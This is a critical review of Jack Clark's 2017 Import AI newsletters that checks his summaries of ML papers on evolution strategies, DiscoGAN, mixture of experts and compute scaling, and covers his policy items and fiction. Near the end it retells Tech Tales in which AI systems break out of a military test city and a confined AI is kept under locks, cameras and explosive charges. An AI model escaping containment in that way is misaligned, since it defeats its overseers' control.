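Clark gave his employer's paper a single sentence in issue 34, under the OpenAI heading. He called evolution strategies a viable alternative that scales better through parallel computing, "so the compute costs can be a bit high". Issue 35 adds only a link to a longer explanation by Andrej Karpathy and others, and asks readers for their opinions of it. Clark deserves credit for mentioning a drawback, but his caveat is only partly right. Training the walking figure took about 198 core-hours on the small machine and 240 on the large cluster, so the much faster run used about a fifth more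 computation. On Atari, the total computation was roughly the same as for the rival method, because evolution strategies skip the backward pass that corrects errors in a network. The clearer drawback is that the method needs more experience, with up to eight times as many steps as its competitor on the harder simulated robot tasks.

Clark did not mention that the method scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. It failed there because when every altered network scores zero, every F in the formula is zero and the parameters don't change. Evolution strategies can handle a reward that comes late, but some network has to reach it by chance first.

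Reinforcement learning has since become a standard part of training language models. In 2025 researchers also used evolution strategies to fine-tune models with billions of parameters, but these methods have not replaced reinforcement learning.

### Handbags into shoes

A GAN needs no reward from a game, because one of its two networks scores the other. The discriminator, D, receives a picture and outputs the probability that it is real. The generator, G, turns random noise, z, into a picture. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest as a single quantity, which D tries to make as large as possible and G as small as possible:

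V(D, G) = average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

The first average is over real pictures, x, and the second is over generated ones. If D gives real pictures a probability of 0.9 and fakes 0.1, V is about −0.21. If G's pictures are so good that D gives every picture 0.5, V falls to about −1.39. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this version as mostly of theoretical interest. In practice, researchers often pursue the same aim by training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead.

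*Learning to Discover Cross-Domain Relations with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2017) describes DiscoGAN, a network designed to turn a picture of a handbag into a picture of a shoe in the same style. The researchers, at SK T-Brain in Seoul, used separate collections of handbags and shoes, so nobody had to supply matching pairs.

A plain GAN isn't enough for this, because the discriminator checks only that the result looks like a shoe. The generator could pass this check by turning every handbag into the same convincing shoe, a common failure known as mode collapse. Kim and colleagues therefore added a second generator that turns shoes back into handbags, and a reconstruction loss that measures how much the restored handbag differs from the original. If every handbag became the same shoe, the second generator could not recover the original handbag, and the loss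 would be high. To keep the loss low, each shoe has to carry information about its handbag, such as colour and pattern. The system applies the same test from shoe to handbag and back, so the generators' total loss has two parts for realism and two for reconstruction.

These losses reward any consistent pairing, even if it isn't the one a person would choose. A system that always turned red bags into blue shoes and blue bags into red shoes could reconstruct both perfectly. Similarly, when the researchers trained DiscoGAN on two sets of car pictures, the angles of the input and output cars were strongly related but reversed, so a car facing left came out facing right. The evidence for handbags and shoes is a set of sample pictures. They look well matched, but the researchers' claim that the shoes also share the bags' "level of fashion formality" is based on looking at them.

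In issue 35 Clark explained DiscoGAN by quoting the paper's sentence about the two kinds of loss. The quotation is accurate, but he didn't mention mode collapse, so a reader would not learn why the method includes the second loss. He also listed "rotating cars" among the things DiscoGAN could do, although the reversed angles were an unintended side effect.

Clark did tell readers to look at failures. Taehoon Kim, a programmer who was not one of the paper's authors, had rewritten DiscoGAN in PyTorch and published the results. Clark noticed that this version seemed to produce poor images from "dense segmentation datasets", pictures in which each region is coloured according to what it shows. He attributed the problem to Kim's version, since a fault in the rewritten code could also have caused it. The paper has no experiment on such pictures, so its readers would have missed this possible limit.

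DiscoGAN has the same structure as CycleGAN and DualGAN, according to *A survey on GANs for computer vision* (2022). By then GANs were losing their lead in image generation to diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in small steps. Most of the well-known image generators of the following years used diffusion models.

### How Clark summarised papers

Clark opens Issue 31 with an appeal for help, because submissions to ICML, a machine learning conference, were about to bring a large number of new papers and he wanted to analyse as many as possible.

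Quoting protected Clark from some mistakes. The long quotations in the Smash Bros. and DiscoGAN items are accurate, and the errors are in the sentences he wrote around them. The worst error, the supposed record on Montezuma's Revenge, was in comparing a paper with earlier work, which he couldn't do by quoting. He could have checked the claim quickly, because the FeUdal paper names the better agent in its section on related work.

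Clark also gave few figures. Of his items on the five papers, only the FeUdal one includes a numerical result, so readers could not see that the Smash Bros. matches were short or that evolution strategies lost more Atari games than they won. His own additions were often more useful than his summaries. He did a reporter's checking by playing Montezuma's Revenge and looking through someone else's DiscoGAN results, and he drew comparisons that were not in the papers.

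## Computing power, policy and fiction

Clark usually left numbers out of his summaries of papers, but he often gave them when the subject was computing power. Three of these items have enough figures to check. His arithmetic was right in one. In another, a mistake made the result look weaker than it was. In the third, he read a total as a rate, which overstated the computing involved by a factor of several hundred thousand.

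### Google's mixture of experts

In *Issue 27*, Clark described a Google method that could lead to neural networks 1,000 times the size of existing ones. His best evidence was that Google's new translation system had trained for six days on 64 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training), while its existing system had trained for six days on 96. The new system therefore used 384 GPU-days instead of 576, a third less.

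In an ordinary network every parameter helps to process every word, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about ten times as much arithmetic. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, broke this link by adding layers that contain many small networks, called experts. Each such layer in the translation system had up to 2,048 of them. A gating network picks a few experts for each word, and the layer adds up their outputs:

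y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

Here x is the input, E is an expert's output and G is the weight that the gating network gives it. The gating network scores every expert, keeps the k highest scores and sets the other experts' weights to zero, so the computer can skip those experts.

If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2, only the first two are used. The softmax function turns their scores into weights that add up to 1, in this case 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73E₁ + 0.27E₂. With 2,048 experts and the same k, the layer would have 512 times as many expert parameters but would still run only two experts. The gating network chooses which experts to use, but k is fixed, so Clark was wrong to write that the network chooses "how many".

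The gating network kept selecting the same few experts, because the ones it used most also learned fastest, so Shazeer and colleagues added penalties for uneven use. In one test, the penalties cut the busiest expert's load from almost 18 times the average to 1.14 times, and the model also predicted text better.

The new translation system had 8.7 billion parameters, 31 times as many as the old one, yet did only 40% as much arithmetic per word. Some of that saving came from cutting the ordinary layers from 17 to 5 rather than from gating. The experts more than made up for the lost layers. On a standard test of English-to-French translation, the new system scored 40.56 and the best version of the old one scored 39.92.

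Clark mistakenly listed Nvidia K80s for both systems. The new one had trained on K40s, an older and slower model. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) puts the top speed of a K80 at 8.5 trillion operations per second and that of a K40 at 4.2 trillion. On those figures, the new system needed about a third of the old one's computing capacity, while Clark's version implies two thirds. A three-day run, which already beat the old system with a score of 40.35, needed about a sixth. Chips rarely reach their top speed, so these ratios are rough, but the saving was clearly larger than Clark's readers would have thought.

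His "1,000X" figure needs more caution. It comes from language modelling experiments in which the largest network, with 137 billion parameters in its expert layer, did worse than one with half as many. Clark ended by looking forward to a follow-up with a trillion parameters, which was the researchers' stated goal. Google passed that number in 2021 with Switch Transformer. By 2026 most of the largest models with downloadable weights were mixtures of experts. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion at a time. The makers of the leading closed models mostly keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't say exactly how common the method is among them.

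### A hundredfold speedup from 128 GPUs

In issue 29, Clark reported that Chainer, free software from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, could train a network 100 times faster on 128 GPUs than on one. He called this extremely good but a sign of "slightly declining returns". The speedup is 78% of a perfect 128-fold gain. A job that takes one GPU 100 hours would take 128 GPUs one hour, so the owner would pay for 28% more GPU-hours.

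Clark blamed the loss on delays and infrastructure, which is correct but incomplete. In *Performance of Distributed Deep Learning using ChainerMN*, Akiba (2017) explains that each GPU holds a copy of the network and calculates corrections from its own 32 images. All the GPUs must then combine their corrections before any can continue, so they spend part of their time communicating.

Clark left out a problem that Akiba thought more serious. When each update draws on too many images, the network learns less from the same data. With 128 GPUs, each update uses 4,096 images, compared with 32 on a single GPU, so one pass through the 1.28 million training images gives the network about 313 updates instead of about 40,000. Akiba wrote that a benchmark reporting only speed "makes no sense", and he also gave the accuracy, 71–72%, which he considered reasonable. He warned that his comparison with rival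 software might be unfair, because his team had tuned Chainer on the cluster used for the test.

The returns soon improved. In October 2017, Akiba, Fukuda and Suzuki (2017) reported 90% efficiency on 128 GPUs, or a speedup of about 115 times.

### A total read as a rate

Issue 32 of *Import AI* covers two projects that used evolution to design image-recognition networks. The larger one, *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017), started with 1,000 very simple networks. Working in parallel, 250 computers each repeatedly picked two networks at random, deleted the less accurate one and copied the other with a random change, such as an extra layer. They then trained the copy and added it to the population. Evolution chose only the design, and the networks learned their parameters by ordinary training, unlike those in OpenAI's work on evolution strategies.

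Clark wrote that the system represented 9 × 10¹⁹ operations "per second", over "hundreds of hours of training". In the paper, that number is the total for an average experiment. The abbreviation "FLOPs" is easy to misread because people use it for both a total number of operations and a number per second.

If the figure were a rate, as Clark read it, 200 hours of training (720,000 seconds) would come to 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 720,000 times the true total. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. A 2017 experiment on pictures 32 pixels wide would then have used about an eighth as many operations as Grok 4.

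The mistake also undermined his heading, "Another, even bigger, invisible, global supercomputer". The supposedly smaller one was DarkCycle, the network of computers behind the other evolution project, which had a peak speed of 9 petaflops, or 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, DarkCycle would finish 9 × 10¹⁹ operations in 10,000 seconds, less than three hours. Google's experiments took days, so the figure gives no reason to think its machine was bigger.

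Clark also gave the accuracy of Google's best single model as 94.1%, but that was the average over five runs, and the best model reached 94.6%. His broader conclusion, that evolution could produce networks close to hand-made ones with less expert knowledge, holds up better. Real and colleagues ran a good control for this, in which they deleted and copied networks at random, ignoring accuracy, and the result was only 87.3%. The best network designed by people scored 96.7%.

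### From the newsletter to "AI and compute"

In May 2018 OpenAI published the analysis from which the GPU speeds above are taken. The acknowledgements thank Clark and four others for their assistance, so he contributed to it, though probably only a little. OpenAI counted the operations in well-known training runs, including that of the Google translation system Clark had used as a baseline in issue 27. It measured them in petaflop/s-days, each equal to about 10²⁰ operations. Google's evolution experiment used about one petaflop/s-day, and OpenAI estimated that training the translation system took 79.

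The main finding was that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold a year. OpenAI attributed this mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel, the problem that Chainer addressed, and to their willingness to pay for the chips. It thought the trend could last several more years. Growth has continued, but more slowly. According to Epoch AI figures updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Grok 4's training run used more than five million times as much compute as Google's evolution experiment.

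OpenAI drew a policy conclusion as well. Some research was becoming too expensive for universities, so governments should consider giving them more money.

### Policy and the measurement of progress

Clark had been trying to connect research papers to policy since the start of the quarter. In issue 24, he announced "Policy Field Notes", a blog post in which he and Tim Hwang of Google looked for the policy implications of papers from NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He called it an experiment and offered to do the same for two other conferences if people were interested. Papers can give policymakers early notice of what companies may sell in a few years. But many results never lead to a product, and both men worked for organisations with papers at such conferences.

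Clark also wanted better ways to measure progress. In issue 28 he asked what could replace Atari games as a measure. Researchers were moving to collections of varied environments, such as OpenAI's Universe and DeepMind Lab, and a single score would miss much of what an agent could do in them. In issue 35 he regretted the end of the ImageNet competition in image recognition, which had given the field "a simple, handy measure for AI progress", and suggested two richer collections of pictures as successors. Neither would have worked for long, because any fixed test stops being informative once most systems do well on it.

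Clark theorized that new datasets predict progress, since researchers release them when they sense that a problem is becoming solvable. He posed this to readers as a question in issue 30 and stated it as fact in issue 32. The theory is plausible, but he mentioned only successes such as ImageNet. To test it, someone would have to count the datasets for problems that stayed unsolved.

The most lasting result of this interest was the AI Index, a new project at Stanford to measure AI progress "in a factual, objective fashion". Issue 34 of *Import AI* advertised for someone to manage it for six months. Clark was one of its five leaders, with Yoav Shoham of Stanford and Google, Raymond Perrault of SRI International, the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Hagar Tzameret of the research firm MIDGAM. They hadn't yet decided what the index would contain. The first report came out late in 2017, and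 by 2026 the index was an annual publication of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, covering investment, legislation and public opinion as well as test results. Two of the founding leaders had ties to companies whose progress they were measuring, which is a reason to check how the index chooses its measures.

Clark gave other policy news a paragraph or less. When Bill Gates proposed taxing robots that replace workers, Clark wondered whether governments should also have taxed Excel. He linked to a petition to move the next NIPS out of the United States because of President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries. A week later he quoted the mathematician Terence Tao on speakers who were cancelling visits. In issue 33 he reported that China had made AI a national priority, though the premier's speech listed it alongside new materials, integrated circuits, biopharmacy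 and 5G.

### Two warnings about misuse

In issue 30 Clark shared a Wired article about people in Middle Eastern war zones who were building gun turrets and small armed robots from consumer technology. He admitted that the machines were crude and that nobody knew how well they worked, but said they showed how quickly people can repurpose technology, "something the AI community should bear in mind as it publishes research and code". The builders had used cheap cameras, robots and software, and Clark gave no example of a weapon made from a published AI paper. He was extrapolating, though not by much, since the code that lets a drone recognise a tree can also help it recognise a person.

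He did not say what researchers should do about it. Five issues later he gave a joke award for "altruistic community service" to Taehoon Kim, the programmer who had rewritten DiscoGAN, because open code speeds up other people's research. Open code also speeds up misuse, but Clark didn't connect the two items. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Clark was by then policy director, held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

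The other warning, in issue 32, came after news that Facebook had trained a system to find signs of suicidal intent in people's posts and alert its staff. According to the report Clark cited, the system was more accurate than people and raised fewer false alarms. He said this seemed to be "an unalloyed social good", but he was unnerved that the same techniques could flag people whose political views were far from the norm. He added that other organisations might have different values from Facebook's.

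Clark was technically right. A text classifier learns whatever distinction its training examples contain, so someone who replaces posts about self-harm with posts by dissidents gets a detector of dissidents. Improving accuracy doesn't prevent this misuse, because it also makes the political version work better. The safeguards are control over the data and over what happens after an alert, which Clark mentioned only briefly.

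He missed a closer example in the same issue. Researchers had used AI to identify the cars in 50 million Google Street View pictures of 200 American towns, and found that the cars helped predict how a town voted. Clark presented this as a cheaper alternative to door-to-door surveys, under a joke about Republicans and pickup trucks. The researchers studied towns rather than individuals, but they were already inferring politics from data that people hadn't meant as political.

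### Tech Tales

Several of the stories at the end of the newsletter imagine other people using a technology from that issue's news. Issue 29 covers a chip from the University of Michigan and the company CubeWorks that runs neural networks on 288 microwatts, so one watt could power more than 3,000 such chips. The researchers had in mind a home security camera that records when a person moves but not when a branch does. Clark joked that people might one day find these chips in their shoes after a walk on the beach.

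In that issue's story, set in Beijing in 2025, drones drop thousands of listening chips on an embassy. The staff vacuum, but the chips keep falling, and some leave the building hooked to a trouser leg or a shoe. Other drones collect the recordings, and a machine assembles them. Clark leaves out some of the engineering, since the real chip was only a processor and a listening device also needs a microphone, a radio and a battery. The story adds the victims' side, in which each chip picks up so little that none seems worth much trouble, and in the end people "just resigned themselves to it".

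The story in issue 33 of *Import AI* starts from the paper *Generative Compression*. Ordinary image compression discards fine detail. The paper's method keeps a very short description of the image, and a neural network trained on similar images fills in the rest with plausible detail. Clark had noticed that at 97-fold compression the network left out the heels on high-heeled shoes and changed the colour of a sneaker. He compared this to human memory, which also fills gaps with invented detail.

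A wrong colour on a shoe hardly matters, but errors matter more in Clark's story, where a funeral home in Boston shows a customer the video will of their dead mother. The file is damaged, so the staff have used software to restore it, and the woman on the wall is "not quite your mother, but if you squint could be". The customer tells them to turn the software off and is left with blurred pixels and a crackling voice. The blur at least makes it clear that something is missing, which the sharp picture hides. Clark could use the story to show why someone might prefer the worse picture, which he couldn't do by describing the errors in the news item. He didn't pursue the legal problem that a will partly invented by software is poor evidence of what the person wanted.

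The story in issue 32 shares ideas with that week's news items. A few paragraphs before it, Clark answered critics of AI hype by citing, as evidence of progress, systems that find extra goals for themselves, which he called a faint and "highly limited" kind of self-governance. The story is a military file on a model city built for testing hostile software. In 2030 the city's operators add this ability, along with evolutionary methods, the subject of the issue's longest item. A year later something gets out, and the military puts a ring of armed bases round the city. In 2033 the bases fail to contain a second breakout.

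In Clark's story in issue 34, a computer is confined to a warehouse in Iceland, where it learns to exchange text through a very narrow channel. Its keepers reward it with more bandwidth and more machines. This resembles CommAI, a Facebook project from issue 28 in which a system learns language by trading single bits with its environment. The computer doesn't know about the locks, cameras and small explosive charges around its enclosure. The technicians are installing a supercomputer for the day when it realises that it can leave its simulated world. They fear what they are building but keep making it stronger. The same issue's short item on DARPA's controls for learning machines doesn't mention this contradiction. Clark, who was OpenAI's communications director, would have found it hard to include it in a news item about AI laboratories. As a forecast, the story was wrong about the confinement,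 because by 2025 companies had connected their language models to the internet and were selling access to them.

The gentlest of these stories, in issue 31, is set in a converted church in Barcelona in 2020, where technicians look after an AI system they call "the math submarine". It explores the edge of what mathematicians have proved, and its answers are "verifiably true, but difficult for a human to understand". Clark had reported in issue 27 on a Google system that helped software search for proofs, and the week after the story he covered a new Google dataset of machine-readable proofs. By 2026 AI systems were producing proofs much like the submarine's answers, in that a computer could check every step but some were far too long for a person to read.

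The technician in the story wonders whether the submarine gets lonely and whether numbers have a texture for it. No paper in the newsletter had addressed these questions. Clark was still ending issues with Tech Tales in 2026.
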